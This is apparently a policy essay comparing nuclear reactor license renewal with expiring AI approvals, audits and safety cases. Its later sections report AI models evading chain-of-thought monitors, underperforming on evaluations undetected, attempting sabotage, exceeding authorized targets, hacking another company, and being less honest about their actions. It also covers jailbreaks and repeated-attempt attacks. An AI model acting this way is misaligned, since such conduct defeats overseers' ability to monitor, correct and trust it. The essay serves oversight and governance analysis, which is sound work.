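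The proposal is stricter in one respect, because it would apply the requirement to identify items and manage their aging to equipment installed after the renewal review but before the extended period. The NRC has treated ordinary plant programs as sufficient for the first forty years of service, but a forty-year renewal could keep this equipment in use for longer. If the NRC approved such a renewal in a plant's twenty-fifth year and the owner installed a new pipe in year 30, the pipe would be fifty years old when the license ended in year 80. With a twenty-year renewal, it would be only thirty.

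### Longer terms for designs, factories and sites

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has lengthened or proposed to remove the time limits on several other approvals. One is the design certification, which approves a standard reactor design that many plants can use. The NRC's *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications* (2025) confirmed that the term of these certifications rose from fifteen years to forty on September 15, 2025.

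The July 2026 proposal would do the same for manufacturing licenses, which allow a company to build reactors in a factory. Their maximum term would rise from fifteen years to forty, with renewals of up to forty. The NRC has never issued a manufacturing license under its current rules, so there is no operating record by which to judge the change. The agency argues that a longer term wouldn't reduce safety, because it could still impose new requirements if it discovered a problem.

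That argument is easier to accept for a design than for an operating plant in one way, because a design doesn't physically age. But knowledge about the design can change, and a certification issued in 2026 could support a new reactor in 2065. The NRC would need to notice what it had learned in the meantime and be willing to act on it without a renewal date to prompt a review.

The NRC proposes that early site permits last until their holders ask to end them, instead of expiring on a set date. These permits settle questions about a site before a company decides to build a reactor there. Dominion Energy, for example, was seeking a twenty-year renewal of its permit for the North Anna site in August 2026.

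The NRC would still treat its safety and environmental findings about the site as settled for only twenty years. After that, a company that wanted to use the permit for a new reactor would have to check and update information on earthquakes, weather, water, geology, nearby industry and population. The permit holder could also update the information earlier by amending the permit, which would start another twenty-year period.

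This contrasts oddly with reactor renewals, where the NRC's safety review leaves out population and changes in the site's surroundings. The two cases differ because an unused site can still be rejected at little cost, while an operating plant is already subject to inspection and new orders. But the permit proposal shows that the NRC could separate the length of a license from the time for which it trusts the evidence. For instance, it could require the owner to submit new evidence on vessel steel and concrete halfway through a forty-year renewal. The July proposal does not require this for renewals.

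### Environmental reviews and hearings

On July 7, 2026, the NRC published a separate proposal to rewrite its environmental rules. It would create new categorical exclusions for license renewals, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A categorical exclusion lets an agency skip a detailed study of a type of action that normally has no significant environmental effect. The proposal would also narrow the effects the NRC considers. Opponents at a hearing could generally dispute only radiological effects within the agency's authority.

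In the Indian Point case, New York successfully challenged the estimated cost of cleaning up after an accident in the NRC's environmental study. If an exclusion applied to a similar case, the NRC might not prepare such a study. The NRC can't remove New York's separate powers under the Clean Water Act and the state's coastal policies. But a state uses those powers when an owner seeks a federal license, so with forty-year renewals it might use them half as often.

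An NRC official denied that the agency was trying to stop the public from commenting. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC addresses NEPA proposed rule in public meeting* reports her saying that people could still comment when staff decided what to study and when they announced an environmental impact statement. This is less reassuring for renewals that fall under a categorical exclusion than for projects that still get a statement, since the purpose of the exclusion is to avoid one.

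The NRC has already changed its hearings through a final rule, published on November 3, 2026, that sorts cases into three tracks and gives the judges strict deadlines. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that renewals will generally go into the middle track, which usually has a twelve-month schedule. The rule applies to cases that the NRC announces from December 3. Indian Point's licensing case lasted almost ten years, so owners have good reason to welcome deadlines, but opponents will have less time to develop complicated technical arguments. The NRC dropped a proposal that would have made opponents argue the merits of a contention before the judges agreed to hear it.

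### Public comments and the state of the rule

People had 45 days to comment on the July proposal. The day after publication, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports nuclear power, asked for more time because the rule covered so many subjects, including renewal (*Request for an Extension of Comment Period*, 2026). The comment period still closed on August 31. That day, the attorneys general of eleven states, including Illinois, California and Massachusetts, filed joint comments (State Attorneys General, *Comments of the Attorneys General*, 2026). A group of fourteen states and Harris County, Texas, had already commented on the environmental proposal (State Attorneys General, *Comments of Attorneys General*, 2026).

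At an online meeting about the July proposal, some members of the public asked whether longer terms would mean longer reviews. Michele Sampson, an NRC deputy director, said the agency still aimed to keep its faster process, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). The question was sensible, because a review that has to support twice as many years, some of them beyond the existing guidance, ought to take more work unless the NRC can save time elsewhere.

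Mike Franovich, the incoming head of the NRC's research office, defended the longer term by saying that the agency had learned a great deal in recent decades. "We're actually applying our knowledge here," he told the American Nuclear Society. He also wanted the NRC to rely less on exemptions, which he called inefficient.

Supporters can also argue that longer renewals would save money. In 2007 the Inspector General put the cost of one application at about $20 million, and with forty-year renewals an owner would file half as many. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the whole July proposal, of which renewal is a small part, would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting. A longer horizon could also justify some safety improvements, such as the $10 million modification in the earlier example, which paid for itself over forty years but not over twenty.

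Critics can reply that the proposal relies on continuing oversight at a time when the NRC is losing people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". The White House's 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Staff shortages are also a reason to avoid repetitive renewal reviews, but the argument for longer terms would be weaker if the NRC lost the staff who would have spent the saved time on inspections.

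The NRC does not appear to have issued the final renewal changes by late November 2026. In August, the American Nuclear Society expected them in December. As of September 1, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which collects the NRC's planned dates, listed February 26, 2027, for the renewal changes and February 8 for the environmental rule. The text could still change, as it did with a different rule that lets reactor applicants reuse federal test data. After comments on that rule, the NRC added a passage reaffirming that its safety standards still applied.

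The NRC proposed another large package of reactor rules on September 11, 2026. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) doesn't list license renewal among the main changes. The package would remove the expiration date from standard design approvals, another way for the NRC to approve a reactor design in advance. It would also revise how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants. If the final version made those requirements harder to impose, the NRC would have more trouble correcting a problem during a forty-year extension, so losing the review at year twenty would matter more.

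## AI approvals and assessments that already expire

A reactor's license ends on a fixed date, inspections recur while it is in force, and some changes to the plant need approval first. Laws on AI use the same three arrangements, but they seldom apply all of them to one system:

- permission that lapses on a date unless someone renews it;
- a periodic duty to reassess, which has no effect on the permission itself;
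- a reassessment that a change triggers, whenever the change happens.

Expiry dates, yearly reviews and change triggers differ most when a company does nothing. A company that ignores an expiry date loses its permission. If it skips a yearly review, it may have to pay a fine, but its model can stay on sale. A change trigger has no effect on a company that doesn't change its system, however old the system gets.

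### Certificates under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some are part of products, such as medical devices, that are already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Others are high-risk because they are used in areas listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, hiring and the courts.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the act's requirements, such as those on training data, accuracy and human oversight. Providers can do many of these assessments themselves. The others require a notified body, an independent organization that a government has designated to do them, which issues a certificate if the system passes.

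The European Commission's *Article 44* limits these certificates to five years for Annex I systems and four years for Annex III systems. The provider can ask for extensions, each up to the same limit, but each one depends on a reassessment.

Under Article 44, reassessment for renewal follows the ordinary conformity assessment procedures, so the notified body can recheck everything it checked the first time, whereas a reactor's renewal review is largely limited to aging. Article 44 also has no equivalent of the timely renewal rule for reactors, so a provider whose reassessment runs late could be left without a certificate even if the system is sound.

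If a notified body finds, before a certificate expires, that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The provider can appeal.

### Which systems need a certificate

The four-year limit does not apply to most of the systems listed in Annex III, because the European Commission's *Article 43* requires their providers to assess them without a notified body. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, gets no certificate and so has no expiry date.

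Biometric systems, such as those that recognize faces at a distance, are the exception. A provider that has fully applied the EU's recognized technical standards can either assess its own system or go to a notified body. The provider generally has to use a notified body if the standards don't exist or it has applied only some of them. When the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator takes the notified body's place.

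For most products in Annex I of the European Union's AI Act, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own safety law. Some of those laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied the relevant standards. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act, confirms that adding AI to a product doesn't by itself remove this option. To use it, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or official specifications that cover all of the act's requirements for high-risk systems.

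| Type of AI | Who assesses it | Longest certificate | Start of the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the standards | 4 years | December 2, 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III | The provider | No certificate | December 2, 2027 |
| Most products in Annex I | Depends on the product's own safety law | 5 years | August 2, 2028 |
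| General-purpose models | No conformity assessment | No certificate | Separate duties in Chapter V |

The last row includes the large models behind chatbots and coding agents. Articles 43 and 44 apply only to high-risk systems, and the act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter that doesn't require a certificate. A developer could still need a certificate for a particular product, such as an emotion recognition tool built on its own general-purpose model.

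Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office is responsible for outside assessments of many high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Notified bodies will do these assessments on the European Commission's behalf. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to other uses in Annex III without new legislation, but it must consider whether there are enough notified bodies. If it did this for hiring software, that software would need a certificate that expires.

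These expiring approvals and assessments don't have much of a track record yet. The European Union's rule on certificates, *Article 44*, has applied since August 2, 2026, but the amendments postponed the requirements that a certificate is supposed to confirm. A biometric system that got a four-year certificate on the first day those requirements apply would need a reassessment by December 2031, so it will be years before anyone can tell whether notified bodies examine a system closely the second time.

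### Changes that require a new assessment

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", whether or not the system has a certificate. A substantial modification is, broadly, a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The duty applies even if the same customer keeps using the modified system.

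Some systems continue to learn after a company has sold them, and reassessing every small update would be impractical. The act therefore exempts changes from reassessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. Suppose a provider plans for its hiring software to retrain each month on new applications, and documents how this may change the software's performance. The monthly updates don't require a new assessment as long as they stay within the plan. If the provider then adapts the software to choose which employees to promote, the exemption doesn't cover that change, because the provider hadn't planned for it.

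A narrow plan from the provider gives the assessor something definite to test, but a vague one could cover changes that nobody has properly examined. When the provider is also the assessor, no outsider routinely checks the plan before the system goes on sale.

A system can also get worse without being modified. Hiring software, for example, might become less accurate because applicants have started using AI to write their résumés. The act deals with this through a separate duty to monitor systems after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2, 2027. Software without a certificate has no expiry date, and the change trigger doesn't apply if the software hasn't been modified, so monitoring and the authorities' inspections have to catch the problem.

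The amendments also generally exempt high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start, unless their designs change significantly afterwards. A bank could keep using a credit-scoring system from 2027 as long as it did not significantly change the design, but a new system sold to a competitor in 2028 would have to meet the requirements. This spares companies from redoing finished work, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements.

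The European Union requires providers and users of AI systems intended for public authorities to comply with its rules by August 2, 2030, even if nobody modifies the systems.

### Yearly reviews in California and New York

American states have concentrated on the most advanced general-purpose models, which the EU's certificates don't cover. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

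Computing used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications counts toward the threshold, so a developer can bring a model under the law by modifying it after release. For example, if a developer trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later used another 3 × 10^25 to improve it, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model.

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The statute sets no standard for the review, so a developer could read the framework, decide it was still adequate and change nothing. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

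SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A large developer's report must summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The large developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. It might set a high threshold, but the framework is public and the developer must comply with it.

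A model needs a transparency report only when its developer releases it to third parties. For internal use, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which they choose and report to the office in writing.

If a company uses a powerful new model for its own research for seven months before releasing it, the three-month schedule would give the state two chances to learn about the risks in that time. But the company must send a summary of "any assessment", which is clearer about when a developer must report than about how often it must test.

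New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate has the same rule, requiring large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. These developers must also send summaries of internal risk assessments to a new state office every three months, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary from the law firm Wiley.

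A developer that misses a yearly review in California breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty. But the developer doesn't need the state's approval to keep offering its models, so missing a review doesn't cancel any approval.

### Filings that expire in New York and Illinois

New York also has a rule that looks much more like a license. Section 1428 of the state's business law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information in the statement changes materially.

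This is permission that expires on a set date, and it applies to the most advanced models. But the statement contains only the developer's names and addresses, its major owners and three contacts for official inquiries. The section requires no safety evidence and sets no standard for renewal. A company could double the capabilities of its models and renew with the same form if its owners and contacts hadn't changed.

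The filing is still useful because officials need to know who is responsible for a model and whom to call when it causes trouble. Contact details may be wrong after two years, so the renewal interval suits this kind of information.

The fine for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. A year of fines comes to $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. The EU's AI Office will be able to impose daily payments of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover to make it submit to an investigation or obey a decision. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum would be about $68,000 a day.

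Illinois adopted a similar filing in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became Public Act 104-0538 in 2026. The disclosure duty starts on January 1, 2027, and the duties on frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The version the Senate passed required developers to renew the statement every year instead of every two. In that version, the statement's contents were almost identical to New York's, and the daily fine was the same.

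### The outside audit in Illinois

The laws in California, New York and Illinois are very similar, but only Illinois requires an outside audit (DLA Piper, 2026). From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance.

Under the Senate's text, which the Illinois General Assembly published, the auditor would need experience with experts in the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would pay for the audit but couldn't make the payment depend on the result. It would have to give the auditor the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

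The auditor would determine whether the developer had substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks, describe any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls. Such an audit should catch a developer that promised to test whether each model could help with cyberattacks and then skipped the test to meet a launch date.

The yearly audit mainly checks whether the developer followed the framework it wrote, so it is less likely to catch flaws in the framework itself. The developer sets the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. If a threshold is too high, the developer can follow its framework exactly and get a clean audit while releasing a model that it should have held back. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, and the third-party work could expose a poor threshold.

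A bad report wouldn't suspend the developer's right to offer its models. In the Senate's version, the attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations would include failing to hold the audit or to follow the framework. Publication of the report might matter more to the developer than the fine, because customers and insurers could read it.

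The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), an earlier bill from Representative Daniel Didech, would have set a tighter public schedule. It would have required developers to publish a risk assessment report at least every 90 days and hire an auditor at least once a year. Like SB 315, it relied on recurring duties and had no safety license to renew.

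### A developer's own interval

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set itself a rule that based new assessments on both technical change and time. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed this way. One sign was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which adjusts the amount of computing for improvements in training methods. The other was the accumulation of six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

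Which limit a developer reaches first depends on how fast its models' effective compute grows. At sixteenfold a year, effective compute quadruples in six months, so both limits arrive together. At tenfold a year, quadrupling takes about seven months, so the six-month limit comes first. At thirtyfold a year, it takes about five months, so the compute limit comes first.

Using both compute and a six-month limit has an advantage over using either alone. Compute is a poor guide to what a model can do after users and developers have found better ways to work with it, and the six-month limit allowed for that. A time limit alone would set the same interval whether a company had barely improved its model or transformed it.

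But the rule was voluntary, and Anthropic replaced the policy in 2026 without needing a regulator's permission. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification, but it still chooses its own intervals for testing models.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Arrangement | Interval or trigger | Who examines safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU certificate, Article 44 | Permission that lapses | At most 4 or 5 years | Notified body |
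| EU reassessment, Article 43(4) | Triggered by change | Substantial modification | Notified body or provider |
| EU rule for older systems, Article 111(2) | Triggered by change, with a fixed deadline for public-sector systems | Significant design change, or August 2, 2030 | Notified body or provider |
| Framework reviews, California and New York | Periodic duty | At least yearly | Developer |
| Transparency reports, California | Triggered by change | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Developer, sometimes with outside evaluators |
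| Summaries of internal risk, California and New York | Periodic duty | Normally every 3 months | Developer |
| Disclosure statement, New York | Permission that lapses | 2 years, or sooner after certain changes | Nobody |
| Disclosure statement, Illinois (Senate text) | Permission that lapses | 1 year, or sooner after certain changes | Nobody |
| Compliance audit, Illinois | Periodic duty | Yearly from 2028 | Outside auditor, mainly for compliance |
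| Didech's bill, Illinois | Periodic duty | 90 days for risk reports, yearly for audits | Developer, with an auditor for compliance |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Triggered by change, with a time limit | Fourfold effective compute, or 6 months of improvements | Developer |

Of these, only the EU certificate makes permission depend on a new outside safety check, and it doesn't apply to general-purpose models. New York and Illinois set an end date for those models, but a developer can meet it by filing a form about ownership. A state could link its existing rules by requiring a recent audit before a developer renews its statement. It would then have to decide what the audit should test and which results would justify refusing renewal.

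## A renewal review for an AI authorization

An invented license can show what a renewal review of a general-purpose AI system would have to examine.

Suppose a regulator authorizes a developer in January 2028 to deploy an AI system for two years. The system is a large model that writes and runs software, searches the web and remembers earlier work for each customer. The figures in this example are made up, and the conclusions about how the license would work are inferences from AI research and the history of reactor licensing.

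To get the license, the developer submitted a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It made four claims:

- On its own, the model almost never managed to break into a well-protected computer network.
- The safeguards stopped every known trick for getting the model to help with an attack.
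- A monitoring program would notice if the model worked against its instructions, because the program could read the model's reasoning.
- The customers were software companies that checked the model's work, so a mistake would do limited damage.

### What ages when the model does not

A trained model consists largely of weights, the numbers set by training. Weights don't degrade with age, so the developer could run exactly the same model in January 2030 as in January 2028. But each claim in the safety case also depends on something outside the weights. The nearest reactor counterpart is a time-limited aging analysis, which can expire while the steel is still sound.

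#### The missing capability

Testers can only report what a model did with the prompts, tools and number of attempts they gave it. Suppose a model broke into a test network in 4 percent of attempts in 2028, and the regulator decided this was too rare to matter. If the attempts are independent and a program can tell when one has worked, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Fifty attempts might have cost too much in 2028, but cheaper computing and a free program that manages the retries could make them routine by 2029.

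Developers discover what a model can do after they train it, and some behavior appears only in conditions close to real use (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). Tests of a model without tools can also miss what it could do with them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked the necessary abilities on DeepMind's test tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack them in deployment. Memory, web access and repeated use could all give the deployed system more information about its situation.

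A model's safety record can also change when someone devises a new test. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reported that its existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time, while its new model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. The testers had turned off Sol's production safeguards, so the 48 percent figure doesn't measure how often customers would have had this problem.

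In the example, a rule requiring reassessment after the developer changed the system would not apply if outsiders wrote the retry program. Incident reports might come only after an attack, and only if someone traced it to the model. An auditor who checked whether the developer had followed its own framework, as Illinois will require, could miss the problem. But an auditor who reran the 2028 tests with 2029 tools would probably find it, without re-examining the rest of the safety case.

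#### Attacks that nobody had tried

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing. It also ran new automated attacks, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Repeating old jailbreaks shows whether the developer has closed known gaps, but finding other gaps requires new attacks.

Incident reports should work well for jailbreaks. When a jailbreak spreads among users, the developer can often see it in the system's logs and block it within days, so it would be foolish to wait for a renewal. Still, a developer that handled every report properly might have blocked 40 new jailbreaks in two years, and that total would cast doubt on its safeguards. A yearly audit could find such a pattern as easily as a renewal review.

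#### Reasoning that monitors can read

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, in a text called a chain of thought. Another program can read this text and raise an alarm if the model is planning something it shouldn't. In a 2025 paper, researchers including some from OpenAI called this safeguard valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

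OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary text, and it judged Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The worrying results came largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. But those results still weaken any safety case that assumes a monitor will see a model's bad intentions in what it writes.

Readability fell from one model to the next, so a change trigger would have caught the drop, as OpenAI's own tests did. If a system's weights stay the same, readability would change mainly if people found new ways to make the model hide its reasoning. Incident reports would be a poor guide, because nobody can report an incident that the monitor and everyone else missed.

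An audit could test the monitoring directly if the auditor had enough access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to place six people inside the company for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo would test four claims, including that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable.

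A review of the whole case could also check how the claims depend on one another. In the example, the finding that the model can't break into networks depends on the assumption that it was trying. If the model can fail on purpose without being detected, doubts about the monitor also weaken that finding.

OpenAI's evidence may contain a similar overlap. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from what Astra left out of it. One auditor could review behavior and another monitoring, and both could do a good job and still miss this.

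#### The customers

By 2030, hospitals and water companies might be using the system too, with staff who no longer check its work. The model would be the same, but a mistake could do far more damage. Barrett and colleagues judge how critical a system is by the severity of the possible harm, how widely people are exposed to it and how well they can control it. They cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update, with no hidden intent behind it, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind's safety case covered use only within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

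This growth could set off a change trigger if the license named the permitted uses or limited the number of customers. Without such terms, no single new customer would be a reason to reopen the license. The NRC excludes similar growth in the population around a reactor from its renewal reviews, but a review of the example license would need to include the growth in customers.

### Keeping a safety case up to date

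Some researchers would keep the evidence current by updating the safety case throughout the system's life. Barrett and colleagues warn that a case with no mechanism for this "degrades silently". They want developers to specify what will trigger a reassessment, how incidents and near misses will change their risk estimates, and when the case will no longer hold. DeepMind's case covered "immediate successors" within four months, but the reviewers criticized this boundary as informal because DeepMind hadn't tied it to measurable criteria.

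They also pointed out a conflict in any safety case that relies on a model lacking certain abilities. Customers want models that plan well and understand their situation, so the developer is working to add some of those abilities.

Lee and colleagues propose a pattern for systems that change often. At each update, the developer argues again that the system is acceptably safe. The developer shows that it followed a procedure for making and reversing changes, that the new version is no worse than the previous one, and that its safety measurements are within limits set in advance. All the evidence is dated and linked to earlier versions.

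The comparison with the previous version could miss a slow decline. Suppose the system refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests in January 2028, and its refusal rate falls by 0.2 percentage points with each monthly update. With 2,000 test requests a month, a drop that small would usually look like chance. After 24 updates the system would refuse only 94.2 percent and let through almost six times the original share of dangerous requests. A comparison with the original version would make the decline obvious.

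Setting limits in advance, as in Lee and colleagues' pattern, would solve this. With a minimum of 98 percent, the developer would notice the change after about six months, well before a two-year license expired. Detecting slow changes as they add up therefore requires a fixed baseline, which a regulator could require without making the license expire. But the limits help only with what somebody chose to measure in 2028. At renewal, reviewers could check whether those were still the right things to measure.

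OpenAI has started using safety cases during development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubted they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines covered only this kind of training, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

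OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for a model: research, internal use and external release. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move to each of the last two. These reviews come when a model is about to gain more access, and since external release is the last stage, no later stage prompts another review. OpenAI continues to monitor the model, but an end date would give someone a reason to re-examine the argument for releasing it.

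### Arguments for an end date

An expiry date would shift the burden of proof to the developer, as it does to a reactor's owner. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which takes the NRC as one of its models for licensing frontier AI, would place this burden on developers at the start by having them make a safety case before development begins. An expiry date would place it on them again once there is a record of real use.

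The burden matters because the developer holds most of the evidence. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind and worked mainly from published documents. They couldn't find a precise definition of severe harm, a description of the complete system, or a clear statement of whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy its model. They wrote that they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material if they had had closer contact.

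An outside group can't make a developer answer its questions, but a regulator could if the developer's license were about to expire. A regulator with the power to demand documents at any time would have much of the same advantage, but it would still have to decide to use that power. With an expiry date, the developer has to submit the documents whether or not anyone at the agency is worried.

Another argument for expiry is that renewal lets a regulator apply newer standards to existing systems. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). If it published a much better test for deception in 2029, a regulator that issued two-year licenses could apply the test to every system within two years, as each came up for renewal. The regulator could also order everyone to use the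 test at once, as the NRC did with emergency equipment after Fukushima, and it should do so for an urgent problem. If it issued no such order, the expiry date would still limit how long an old system could go without the test.

A regulator that renewed several licenses in the same year could also compare them. News outlets reported that Astra used looped Transformers, a design that reuses a model's layers so that the model can do more work without writing it down. According to Fortune (2026), some experts were alarmed mainly because other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read the models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industrywide standard for readable reasoning. Without such a standard, each developer could justify a small loss of readability as no worse than its competitors'.

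Renewal could also give outsiders a hearing. OpenAI's assessors have unusual access, but on terms they agreed with the company. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers how these limits affect its conclusions.

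Those terms don't provide for a hospital workers' union or an independent security researcher with their own evidence. A public hearing could, though discussing in detail how safeguards fail might help attackers. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving trusted reviewers controlled access to sensitive evidence, which would work for some participants but wouldn't make the hearing fully open. The hearing would also need a broad enough scope, since opponents of Indian Point could attend one but couldn't raise their main concerns.

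### Arguments against an end date

#### Models don't last long enough

Less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI canceled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer could easily lose interest in a model before a two-year license for it expired. By 2030, the developer in the example might have replaced its model several times.

This is a good objection to an expiry date as the main check on an individual model. But OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest with users about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go ahead without permission. A replacement can be worse than the model before it, so it needs a review before release, which an expiry date in 2030 wouldn't provide. The date makes more sense for an older system that customers keep using, or for the developer's permission to go on releasing models.

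If anyone can download a model's weights, the regulator could stop the developer from offering the model when its authorization expires in 2030, but copies already downloaded would keep working. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers of such models often can't monitor how people use them, and that people with the weights can remove safeguards, frequently with little computing power. For these models, the decision to release the weights matters much more than the later decision on renewal.

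#### Triggers work faster

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a new model for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Reviewing the model on a fixed schedule would have been less useful than responding to these failures.

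OpenAI's newer monitoring is meant to be even faster, issuing an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests a violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the monitoring is estimated to require additional computing equal to 20 percent of the computing being monitored.

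Nobody should wait for an expiry date to act on a danger like this. But an alert depends on the monitor detecting something, and these are OpenAI's own rules, which it can change.

Capability can also trigger a review. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they could monitor the model. This puts the burden of proof on the developer without an expiry date, and it applies just when a new model may bring new risks.

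OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The model in the example would have the same perplexity on the same text in 2030 as in 2028, even if new tools had made it far better at breaking into networks. The other evaluations might detect the difference, but only if someone repeated them. InfoCom also reported that the proposal left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

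#### Reviews become routine

Reviewers of AI renewal applications could get into the habit of repeating what applicants told them, as the Inspector General found at the NRC, particularly if each application resembled the last one.

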